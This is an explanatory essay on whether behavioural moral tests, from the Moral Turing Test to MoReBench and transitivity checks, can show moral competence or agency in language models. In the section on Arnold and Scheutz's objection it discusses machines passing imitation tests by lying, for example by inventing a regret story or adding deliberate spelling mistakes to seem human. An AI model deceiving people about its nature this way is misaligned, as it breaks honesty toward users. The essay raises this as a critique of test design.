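# Whether behavioural moral tests can establish moral competence in AI

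## Moral performance, moral competence and moral agency

A behavioural moral test presents an AI system with a morally significant case and scores only what the system says or does, not how it produces the answer. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do well on many such tests, and some people conclude that the models are morally competent, or even moral agents. Whether that follows depends partly on what a test can reveal about a system's inner workings, and partly on the older philosophical question of whether the right inner workings would be enough.

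Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave twelve language models 50 medical dilemmas and told them to answer as an experienced physician advising a patient. In one dilemma, a patient is in a psychiatric emergency, and the doctor must either discharge them or hold them in hospital involuntarily, which protects them from harm but overrides their autonomy. The models often named values on both sides before making a recommendation, and their recommendations were steady. When asked each question ten times, the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of the cases. The 25 physicians who worked through the same dilemmas, by contrast, often disagreed with one another. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option.

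*Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* quotes Craig Klugman, a bioethicist at DePaul University, who objects that an AI ethicist is not equivalent to his decades of clinical ethics work. But suppose a model identifies the risk to the patient, gives proper weight to the patient's refusal, and recommends something that a hospital ethics committee would endorse. That shows that the model can produce a sound answer to this question, but any further claim about the model is an inference.

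### Performance, competence, agency and status

Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, for whatever reason, while moral competence means the capacity to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, emphasised this distinction in a 2026 paper in *Nature* and proposed new kinds of test. "You can perform well but not understand," co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026).

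A student who copies the right answer from a neighbour in an ethics exam has performance without competence. Her answer depends on what the neighbour wrote rather than on the facts of the case, so she would have copied a mistake too. A competent answer changes when a morally relevant fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant one does. May's own example is lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

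Empathy in medicine offers a parallel. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* discusses a study in which medical professionals rated a chatbot's replies to 195 medical questions from Reddit as more empathetic than clinicians' replies, without knowing which were which. The article accepts the ratings but denies that the chatbot has any empathy. That denial is open to dispute, but the ratings alone could not refute it because the raters judged only the text.

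A model can also have moral competence and still score poorly on a test. Haas and colleagues borrowed their terms from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on a given occasion. A tired native speaker may garble sentences but still knows the grammar. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that scores have similarly understated models' abilities on MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking criteria written by philosophers. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B scored 53.5% when it wrote an open-ended analysis of each case. When Zhu and Lazar asked it to write marking criteria instead, its criteria covered 86.2% of the content of the philosophers' criteria. This is good evidence that open-ended answers understate what a model can draw on, but weaker evidence of competence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far stronger model,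 covered only 83.6%, so the measure may mostly reflect general knowledge of what belongs on such a list.

Other authors define "competence" differently. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Taken by itself, that definition would cover a student who copies a reliably good neighbour, though their actual test requires more. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems* uses Georg Lind's psychological test, which ties competence to Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that the benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the models. A finding that a model "has moral competence" therefore means little until one knows which definition the researchers used.

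Moral agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. It requires more than competence. Someone with a severe compulsion to steal may understand exactly why theft is wrong and judge other people's thefts carefully, yet be unable to govern his own conduct by that judgement. He is competent at judging theft, but he lacks at least part of what agency over his own stealing requires. Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes a related distinction within competence, between analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, and practical competence, the disposition to act as they require. Either can occur without the other, since some people know the right action but are disinclined to take it, and others do the right thing by instinct but reason badly about it. The disinclined person is still answerable, though, while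 the compulsive thief may not be. The psychiatric case tests analytical competence at most, because the model only recommends a hold or a discharge and someone else has to carry it out.

Moral status is a separate matter. An entity has it if it can be wronged, and giving good advice about an involuntary hold is not evidence that the adviser can be. A newborn has moral status but not moral agency. Examples of agency without status are harder to find, and all are disputed. The best may be a company, which on some accounts acts for reasons and answers for its conduct, and which many people doubt can be wronged over and above the people in it. Lazar further distinguishes "personhood", which he reserves for beings that have rights against others and can be wronged, from "moral patiency", which covers beings whose interests merely count; shrimp might have moral patiency but certainly lack personhood.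 Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) also distinguish competence, agency and status in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

### Behaviour and functional organisation

Philosophical behaviourism says that to have a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. To be in pain, for example, is to be disposed to wince, complain and take painkillers. If the same held for moral competence, a system disposed to answer every moral case well would be competent by definition, whatever its internal workings. Few philosophers now accept behaviourism about the mind. Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves to show no sign of it, and a good actor can show every sign of pain without feeling any. Behaviour can still be evidence of a mind, and Descartes treated speech this way while holding that the mind itself was something else. As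 Freire and colleagues recount, he thought that the apt use of words across endlessly varied situations was the only reliable outward sign of thought.

Functionalism about mental states holds that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is its functional role, meaning the pattern of its inputs, its outputs and its relations to other internal states. On this view, pain is whatever state bodily damage typically causes and that in turn causes distress, the belief that something is wrong and the desire to make it stop. The super-Spartans no longer pose a problem, since their pain still causes the distress and the desire even though a further desire suppresses the wince. The material does not matter, so silicon could in principle play the same role as neurons. Opponents such as John Searle reply that at least some mental states, above all consciousness, depend on the causal powers of particular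 physical materials, so a perfect functional copy of a brain might lack them. Functionalism does not by itself imply that any existing machine has a mind, because a machine might have the wrong functional organisation.

Two systems can behave the same way but differ in functional organisation. For example, one device might multiply by looking up products in a stored table, while another carries out long multiplication. They give the same answer for every pair of numbers in the table, and their behaviour differs only when someone enters a number that the table lacks. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length. Within that limit it would converse like an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have the intelligence of a toaster. No real system could hold such a table, but the example still refutes the claim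 that good conversation guarantees intelligence. A table of moral advice would likewise refute the claim that good moral advice guarantees moral competence.

Asking a model to explain its advice does not solve this problem, because the explanation is also an output. Evidence about organisation has to come from elsewhere, for instance from the numerical activations inside the network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers could detect "moral foundations" (broad categories of moral concern, such as care and fairness) in a model's hidden activations, particularly in its middle layers. This goes beyond a behavioural test, but Freire and colleagues point out that a network can contain information without using it. They also describe a stronger kind of experiment, on a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The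 researchers found an internal representation of the board, altered it, and saw the model's moves change accordingly, which showed that the representation helped determine those moves.

### From passed tests to moral agency

With these terms in hand, the reasoning from good answers to moral competence or agency has four steps.

1. The system passes behavioural moral tests.
2. The best explanation of its passing is that it has a certain functional capacity: it picks out the morally relevant considerations, weighs them, and answers as it does because of them.
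3. That capacity is sufficient for moral competence, or for moral agency.
4. So the system is morally competent, or is a moral agent.

Step 1 is harder than it looks because it needs a standard for passing. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. In hard cases there may be no single judgement to match. Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, put 60 medical dilemmas to five models and found that pairs of models agreed 79% of the time. They set no reference answers and state that their results do not establish ethical correctness. The psychiatric case likewise offers no single judgement to match, since physicians and models were both sharply divided on it. Still, most people can tell good moral advice from bad in many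 ordinary cases, so it would be odd to base doubts about AI competence on the claim that nobody can.

People who study the tests direct most of their criticism at step 2. They do not dispute that the models give good answers, but they say that something other than moral competence may explain them. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it as the possibility that a model imitates the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. For example, a model trained on thousands of discussions of involuntary treatment might reproduce their typical structure. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

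How damaging this is depends on what "establish" means. If it means to prove a claim, so that the evidence leaves no room for the claim to be false, Block's machine is enough to show that no behavioural test establishes moral competence. But answers alone couldn't prove anyone's moral competence in this sense, human or otherwise. In the weaker sense, to establish a claim is to give evidence that raises its probability, perhaps by a great deal. A pass does this whenever a competent system is more likely to pass than an incompetent one, and how far it raises the probability depends on how much more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone starts out 20% confident that a model is competent and thinks a competent model would pass nine times in ten. If an incompetent model trained on enough ethics texts would pass eight times in ten, a pass raises that confidence only to about 22%.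 If an incompetent model would pass just one time in ten, the same pass raises it to about 69%. The dispute over step 2 is largely about which of these situations the existing tests are in.

Anti-functionalists about moral agency dispute step 3. They can grant that the system has the functional capacity described in step 2 and still deny that it is a moral agent. Some hold that agency also requires consciousness, and they imagine "moral zombies" that behave and process information as we do but have no inner experience. Functionalism about moral agency is distinct from functionalism about mental states and from moral functionalism, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's theory of what moral words mean, so a person can accept one and reject another.

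The strength of the attack depends on which conclusion step 3 is meant to support. Suppose moral competence is the capacity to answer well because of the relevant considerations, and "because of" means only that those considerations steer the output in the right way. Then step 3 is close to trivial, since step 2 has already described a competent system. An opponent can reply that "because of" should mean more, and that a competent judge must grasp a consideration *as* a reason. Freire and colleagues note that if the term "moral competence" is reserved for agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not qualify. If competence is understood in such a demanding sense, or if the conclusion concerns full moral agency, step 3 is a substantial philosophical thesis and needs its own argument. An easy mistake is to accept step 3 because it is nearly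 trivial in the first sense, and then to state the conclusion in the more demanding one.

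## The Moral Turing Test

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer, and in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and then says which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. Later writers turned this "imitation game" into the Turing test, which a machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell it from the human.

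Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the Turing test to ethics in a 2000 paper, *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent*. In their Moral Turing Test, the interrogator asks only about morality. She might ask whether it is wrong to break a promise to someone who has since died, then press both the human and the machine for their reasons. The machine passes if interrogators identify it no more often than they would by guessing. The test is appealing partly because it can be run without settling which answers are right. Philosophers disagree about what makes an act wrong, but most people can discuss the question sensibly, and that ability is the test's standard.

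Because this version tests only conversation, Allen and his co-authors also described one that tests conduct. The interrogator reads descriptions of morally significant things a human and a machine have done, with identifying details removed, and again tries to identify the machine.

A machine can fail both versions by behaving better than people. If the human participants excuse their own small lies and forget about anyone who isn't in the room, while the machine does neither, an interrogator would soon learn to recognise the machine by its good behaviour. Allen and his co-authors therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the judge says which of the two acts less morally. The machine passes if judges do not choose it significantly more often than they choose the human. This version does not penalise a machine for being better, but the result depends on the human in the comparison.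 A machine can also pass despite some terrible actions if it does well enough on the rest.

### GPT-4 against undergraduates

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports what seems to be the first systematic use of either kind of test. The researchers tried modified forms of both on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and five broke only a social convention, such as eating with one's fingers in a restaurant. Raters then picked the best student answer for each act.

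GPT-4 answered the same questions in at most 600 characters. The researchers kept its first answer to each question and did not tell it to pass itself off as human. About the robbery, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy, and added that the stolen money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

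A sample of 286 American adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, then read the answers in pairs. The researchers did not at first mention that a machine had written some of the answers, and only seven participants guessed it. For each pair, participants answered ten questions, such as which answer they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous. They favoured GPT-4 on seven of the questions, including those on fairness and trustworthiness, and there was no reliable difference on compassion, emotion or bias, so GPT-4 passed the comparative test.

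The margin was modest, however. Across ten pairs of answers, the median participant favoured GPT-4 over the student on virtue only one more time than the reverse, and on intelligence three more times. The student answers were also a fairly weak comparison, since even the best of 68 answers from an introductory course may not be very good. Aharoni and colleagues suggest a harder comparison with graduate students or academics in philosophy.

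The researchers then told participants that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median participant was right about seven pairs in ten, although the researchers had predicted that people would do no better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the original kind of test. The share of participants who identified its answer ranged from 58%, for a case about setting a fire, to 82%, for one about trying on a shirt in a shop.

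When the researchers offered a list of possible differences between GPT-4's answers and the students', 70% of participants chose word choice and 70% chose length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. In written comments, participants also often described GPT-4's answers as more rational and less emotional. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants also recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better than the students'. If so, GPT-4 failed the test in the way that Allen and colleagues had foreseen.

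The study's figures give this suggestion little support. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the breaches of convention, but they were slightly better at spotting the machine on the breaches of convention. If quality had been the main clue, they should have been better at spotting it on the moral transgressions. Ten pairs are too few to settle the matter, but style seems the more likely explanation.

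### Detection and agreement

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) studied how people's guesses about who wrote an answer relate to their agreement with it. The paper appeared in August 2026, two years after the GPT-4 study, but tested two older models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The researchers collected their data between February and May 2024.

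The researchers presented 60 scenarios to 30 people and ran each model 30 times on each scenario. Every response consisted of a yes-or-no verdict and a short justification. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The hardest were "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

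New participants read these responses one at a time. For each one, they said whether a human or an AI had written it, and whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They received a bonus of five cents for every correct identification. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the machine responses came from text-davinci-002 and 71% of the time when they came from the more advanced text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-003 tended to repeat the wording of the question, explaining at length why something was or was not "appropriate", and participants often took that word as a sign of a machine.

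These rates and the rate for GPT-4 are close to the 70% in Turing's prediction, but the comparison is loose. The participants in both studies only read finished text, and they might have done better if they could have asked follow-up questions, as Turing's interrogator could.

In a third experiment, Garcia and colleagues disguised text-davinci-002's justifications by having a GPT-3.5 model rewrite them in simple language, with the same meaning, in under 120 characters and with an occasional spelling mistake. Another 77 participants judged the results. Detection fell, to below 60% on the personal dilemmas, but stayed above chance. The rewriting may have lost some of the reasoning because of the character limit. Still, it brought the system closer to passing the test, although there is no reason to expect shorter answers and a few typos to improve a system's moral judgement.

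The findings on agreement are harder to interpret. Participants agreed more with the human responses when nothing moral was at stake, and showed no significant preference on the impersonal dilemmas. On the personal dilemmas they agreed more with the machines, although for text-davinci-002 alone the difference was not significant. This may reflect a preference for text-davinci-003's verdicts rather than better reasoning by the machines, because the score averaged agreement with the verdict and agreement with the justification. On these dilemmas, text-davinci-003 was less likely than the human respondents to endorse sacrificing one person for several, and participants tended to reject justifications that dwelt on the number of lives saved.

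Participants also agreed less with responses that they *believed* a machine had written, whatever the true source. This held for all three kinds of scenario when the researchers pooled the first two experiments, though not for text-davinci-003's personal dilemmas taken separately. Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias and suggest that people favour humans as members of their own group. Disagreement could also cause the belief, since a reader who finds an answer repugnant may decide that a machine wrote it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to label responses "human" or "AI" at random and see whether the label alone changed agreement.

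Garcia and colleagues present their results as a snapshot of the GPT-3.5 generation and recommend repeating the tests on newer systems. The same caution applies to the GPT-4 results. Neither study can show how often people would recognise a current model, or how its answers would compare with a philosopher's.

### Arnold and Scheutz's objection

Long before these experiments, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argued in *Against the moral Turing test* that the test is the wrong way to evaluate a machine's conduct. They had in mind autonomous systems such as social robots, which do things to people as well as talk to them.

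Their first premise is that a test based on imitation is open to deception. A machine passes the original test by being indistinguishable from a human, but some honest answers would reveal that it is a machine. Suppose the interrogator asks what it most regrets doing to a friend. A machine that admits to having no friends will probably fail, while one that invents a touching story may pass. The test thus favours lying, which in most other settings would count against a moral agent. The spelling mistakes added in the third GPT-3.5 experiment were a mild and successful deception of this kind.

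Arnold and Scheutz also argue that imitation can conceal bad reasoning, much as a copied exam answer can. Human behaviour is not always a good model, and a test of resemblance to humans gives designers no reason to let a system behave better than people usually do, even if it could.

The last premise concerns accountability. If a hospital robot gives a patient the wrong drug, the hospital needs to know why the robot did it and whether it will do it again. Knowing that the robot talks about medical ethics just as a nurse would doesn't help. Being indistinguishable from a human is therefore the wrong target for a system that must be accountable. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a Moral Turing Test is insufficient for evaluating such a system ethically, even if the test is extended to cover all of the machine's moral behaviour as well as its conversation.

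They propose verification in its place. Designers would build the system so that its decision-making is transparent and explicitly represents the norms it follows. Other people could then inspect that process and predict the system's behaviour from it. The hospital robot, for example, might contain a norm against giving a drug before confirming the patient's identity and consent. An engineer could find that norm, trace how it constrains the robot's actions, and check that nothing overrides it.

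The objection about deception applies mainly to the original test. In the comparative version, the judge is not trying to identify the machine, so the machine gains nothing by pretending to be human, and it gets credit for behaving better than people. But the objections about reasoning and accountability apply to both versions. A judge who compares two answers or actions still does not learn how either party arrived at them.

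Verification is also difficult in practice because a large language model does not contain a readable list of norms. Its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and researchers can so far interpret only parts of what these do. Arnold and Scheutz's argument suggests keeping such models out of roles where someone must be able to account for each decision, rather than rejecting verification as too demanding.

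A successful verification would show that the robot withholds the drug *because* consent is missing, which is closer to moral competence than anything a Turing test can show. But it would not settle whether the robot was morally competent, since the designers, not the robot, would have worked out that consent matters, and the robot might be unable to handle a case they had not foreseen.

### Fair play for machines

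Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, replies that a test in Turing's spirit need not depend on imitation. He is concerned with value alignment, the project of getting AI systems to conform to human values and interests. He does not claim that passing such a test would make a machine a moral agent. For value alignment, it does not matter whether the machine is a genuine agent, because even a mindless machine can be dangerous if its behaviour is badly misaligned.

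Estrada starts from a 1947 lecture in which Turing answered a critic of machine intelligence. The critic pointed out that, for certain logical systems, no machine can determine for every formula whether it is provable. A machine built for that task must therefore sometimes give no answer, whereas a human mathematician would look for new methods until she found one that worked. Turing replied that mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and that we give them another chance, while a machine would probably not be given one. He asked for "fair play" for the machine. On Estrada's reading, the imitation game serves the same purpose, because hiding who is who stops the interrogator from holding the machine to a stricter standard.

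A machine passes Estrada's version of the test when it meets the standards we already apply to people doing the same task. It does not have to resemble a person or fool anyone. Estrada accepts that we may sometimes want different standards, such as stricter safety rules for driverless cars than for human drivers. In such cases fair play draws attention to the difference, which may be justified.

This answers the complaint about imitation, and it can also cover accountability. We judge nurses partly by whether they can explain what they did and why, so a fair test would require the hospital robot to do the same. Conversation alone would not be enough, because a robot can discuss consent impeccably and still give the drug without it.

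Estrada's principle is less helpful on moral competence. He observes that we don't usually suspect other people of merely imitating when they talk to us, so suspecting only machines may breach fair play. This is close to ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour that would justify a moral attribution to a human should justify the same attribution to a machine. But we do suspect people when we have grounds to. An examiner who learned that a candidate had memorised a book of model answers would rightly give less weight to her excellent paper. The facsimile problem gives similar grounds for doubt about language models. Fair play allows us to discount their answers for that reason, because we would apply the same standard to a person.

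### What the judges' responses measure

Every version of the test relies on people's reactions, either which answer they prefer or which one they think a machine wrote. These reactions depend on the quality of the answers, but also on their spelling and length and on the answers they are compared with. For example, the same ten answers from GPT-4 might have lost to those of a panel of moral philosophers.

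Passing the comparative test is therefore good evidence that readers like those in the sample find a model's moral explanations at least as good as the human ones shown alongside them. This matters in practice because people may act on advice that impresses them, and Aharoni and colleagues worry that the public will accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. A pass is weaker evidence that the explanations really are as good, since a fluent but poor argument can impress readers. Tests that score a model's reasons against a written standard rely less on such impressions.

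The pass is even weaker evidence of moral competence. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on human ratings of its answers, so one would expect it to please human raters whether or not it identifies what makes robbery wrong. Aharoni and colleagues doubt that current models have moral intelligence. They note that GPT-4 could distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, but that criminal psychopaths can too.

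Failing the original test is hardly evidence of incompetence either. Most participants who picked out GPT-4 said its word choice or the length of its answers helped them, and a wise human adviser with an unusually formal style might fail for the same reason.

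## Tests of moral reasons rather than verdicts

Instead of relying on readers' impressions, researchers can compare a model's answers with a fixed standard, usually a human verdict. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested language models on ethics. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgements with reference answers, such as those of crowd workers or experts. Researchers tested verdicts in all but one of the papers, but asked for justifications in only 33.

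Agreement with human verdicts is weak evidence of moral competence. On a question with two possible answers, a system that guesses will match the human verdict half the time. Many of the test cases are also on the internet, so they may have been in a model's training data. More basically, a matching score measures how well a model predicts people's answers, and Kilov and colleagues point out that this is different from reasoning well. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would get full marks for agreement even though it repeated their mistakes, such as assuming that multiplication always makes a number bigger.

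In a 2022 study by Albrecht and colleagues, models got "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. The team could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

### The roadmap in *Nature*

Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing moral competence and suggest how to deal with each. The first, the facsimile problem, is that language models have in effect memorised the moral questions that experts devised for humans, along with the published commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial questions that the models have not seen before and that an imitator would get wrong.

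*Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes an unusual example, also published in *Nature*, in which a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. Suppose that the son is infertile and his wife provides the egg. The donor is then both the child's genetic father and, within the family, its grandfather, while the son will be raising his own half-sibling. A model that relies on the resemblance to incest will condemn the arrangement as incest. But the usual objections to incest concern sex within a family, the abuse of power that often goes with it, and the risk of genetic disorders when the parents are closely related. Here nobody has sex with a relative, and the wife is not related to the donor. A competent answer would discuss other concerns that may apply, such as whether the son felt pressured and what the parents will tell the child.

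A single good answer would not show much, because a model that approves of all fertility treatment would also avoid the mistake. A second version of the case, in which the egg comes from the son's sister and his wife carries the pregnancy, helps rule out such blanket approval. There is still no sex between relatives, but the child's genetic parents are now a father and his daughter, so the objection about genetic disorders applies in full. A model that responds to the relevant considerations should be far more critical of this version.

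Such questions don't stay new for long. The sperm-donation case has now appeared in a famous journal and in the news, so later models may well be trained on it. Testers will need to keep writing new ones.

The second obstacle is moral multidimensionality, which means that many features can affect whether an act is right, and their importance depends on the context. According to UAB Reporter, Haas and colleagues propose building each question from interchangeable details, some morally relevant and some not, and checking which of them change the model's answer. They also want testers to vary the wording and format. They cite a case in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or required a short answer in their own words.

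The third problem is moral pluralism, the fact that moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life. Better questions can't solve this, because the testers themselves will disagree about the right answer. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort.

### A lie to a spouse

May's example of lying to one's spouse is simple enough to make into a complete test. The basic case might read: "Sam tells his wife that he has to work late on Monday. In fact, he spends the evening planning a surprise party for her birthday." In another version, Sam spends the evening playing poker with money that the couple had agreed to save. The testers also change Monday to Tuesday in each version, which gives four versions. They present each one many times, in several wordings and always in a new conversation, and ask how wrong the lie is on a scale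 from 0 to 100.

The scores below are invented. They show what three different systems might answer on average.

| Version | Competent system | System that condemns every lie | System that reacts to the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, Monday | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Poker, Tuesday | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Party, Monday | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Party, Tuesday | 10 | 80 | 10 |

A morally competent system should score the poker and party cases very differently, and the day should not change either score. The exact scores matter less, since reasonable people could give the poker lie a 60 or a 90. All three systems look equally good if they are tested only on the Monday poker case.

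A model could still pass because it has learned that surprise parties are a standard excuse for lying. To check this, testers can add that Sam's wife hates surprise parties and once made him promise never to throw her one. The story still includes a surprise party, but the party no longer excuses much, so a competent system's score should rise.

The day of the week can also become relevant. If Sam has promised to be home every Tuesday so that his wife can go to an evening class, lying about Tuesday is worse than lying about Monday. Testers therefore can't apply one list of relevant features to every case. They have to judge what matters in each one, which is a substantive moral question, as the philosopher Nick Zangwill stresses in his argument against moral functionalism.

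This is still a behavioural moral test, because it scores only the answers. But an incompetent system is much less likely to produce the right pattern of answers across many versions than to get one verdict right, so a pass is better evidence of moral competence.

### Picking out what matters

In the lie test, almost every detail in Sam's story is there for a reason. Kilov and colleagues argue that most moral test cases are too easy in this way. The cases leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" that signal a wrong, and end with an explicit dilemma. By contrast, someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to notice that the injury matters and the weather doesn't.

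Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, giving reasons why they matter, combining those reasons into a judgement, and recognising what further information would help. They gave the tasks to six language models and to members of the public. In the first experiment, each model answered 12 cases from published datasets, and each human participant answered three. The researchers picked the best human response to each case, and 590 other people then compared responses in pairs without an answer key.

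No model did significantly worse than the humans on any task. OpenAI's GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five tasks. Its largest advantage was in identifying relevant features, where its estimated score implies it would win about 58% of comparisons with the human response.

In the second experiment, the researchers removed morally loaded language from 12 unpublished cases and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. Claude and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighting the features. None of the models differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

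This suggests that the neat cases overstated the models' ability, but it doesn't show why. The second set of cases was new as well as noisy, so the models may have done worse because they hadn't seen these cases in training. The judges did not rate the philosophers' responses significantly higher than the public's on any task, which could mean that philosophers have no advantage on everyday cases. But if they do have one and the judges missed it, the judges' comparisons of models and humans are less informative too.

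A larger study from the same group had a different result. Lazar reports that the team generated over 4,000 cases, selected 1,000, and had models list the relevant features of each, first without distractions and then with irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript, or other distractions added. The models picked out much the same features both times. A very small model did far worse with the distractions, so the test was not trivially easy. However, the test measured whether a model's two lists agreed, so a model that overlooked the same important feature both times would do well. Lazar acknowledges that the test may not be sensitive enough. Still, with 1,000 cases instead of 12, the larger study is the better evidence on whether noise alone distracts models, and it suggests noise mostly does not.

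### Marking the reasoning

Another approach is to have experts write down in advance what good reasoning about a case should include. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 dilemmas, including whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend made to show they care. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 marking criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response gets 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse.

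The researchers applied the criteria mainly to models' "thinking traces", the text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. For some commercial models, only a summary of this text was available. Another language model did the marking.

The 14 models in the results satisfied 81.1% of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those on logical process, which covers how a response weighs conflicting considerations. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention that relying on a tutor could weaken pupils' independent thinking and so hurt them in upcoming tournaments.

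In a related set of 150 cases, the researchers told models to reason within a given moral theory. This is relevant to pluralism because a model whose users hold different moral views may need to reason from more than one. Models averaged 65.9% on Kantian ethics and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics and 56.7% on a contract theory based on David Gauthier's work.

An advantage of *MoReBench* is that its scores don't depend on the verdict. Experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two groups of arguments averaged almost the same score, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The best models got roughly 60% or 70%, and Lazar complains that nobody knows what such a score means without a human comparison. The experts' arguments provide a rough comparison, and the models' scores look respectable beside them. However, the experts wrote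 only about 500 words each, and a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion.

Length may also explain why, in several model families, a smaller model outscored the largest one. The researchers suggest that smaller models spell out more of their steps. If so, the score partly measures how much a model writes down. Some of the shortfall may also come from the criteria. Lazar says models' scores improved significantly when his team rewrote ambiguous ones, which fits Zhu and Lazar's finding that models are good at writing such criteria. *MoReBench* shows fairly well that models can produce much of the content of a good moral analysis, but it is less informative about whether that content determines their answers.

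### Coherence across cases

A model could analyse every case well and still contradict itself from one case to the next. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for one such contradiction, a failure of transitivity. If a model judges that act A is worse than act B and that B is worse than act C, it should also judge that A is worse than C. Otherwise, the three acts cannot be ranked by how wrong they are.

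The researchers used short descriptions of acts that violate seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. For each of the 21 possible pairs of principles, a model had to say which act was morally worse, answering only "1" or "2". The researchers repeated this at six levels of severity and with the two acts in both orders, so each of the five models produced 12 sets of 21 choices. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of collecting many answers.

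Because the answers were probabilities, the researchers had to decide how much variation to allow. P(x, y) is the probability that a model calls x worse than y. On their most lenient test, a model passes if there is a single ranking such that P(x, y) is at least 1/2 whenever x ranks as worse than y. A stricter test raises the threshold to 9/10. A third test allows the model to switch between several rankings, as long as each is transitive. A model that always calls x worse than y, and y worse than z, must still always call x worse than z. More generally, P(x, z) must be at least P(x, y) + P(y, z) − 1.

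Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 passed the lenient test, 8 passed the strict one, and 13 passed the test that allowed several rankings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the lenient test and 6 passing the strict one.

A pass rate of 60% is better than it may sound, because passing by luck is very unlikely. Of the roughly 2.1 million ways to choose the "worse" act in each of 21 pairs, only 5,040 fit a ranking, so a system that tossed a coin for every pair would pass the lenient test about once in 400 tries. The models' choices clearly had some structure. The strict test is also rather demanding, since a thoughtful person might well waver between two wrongs that are about equally bad.

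The effect of order is harder to excuse, because swapping which act came first left the morally relevant facts unchanged. Yet the swap changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven violations, but second from last with the order reversed.

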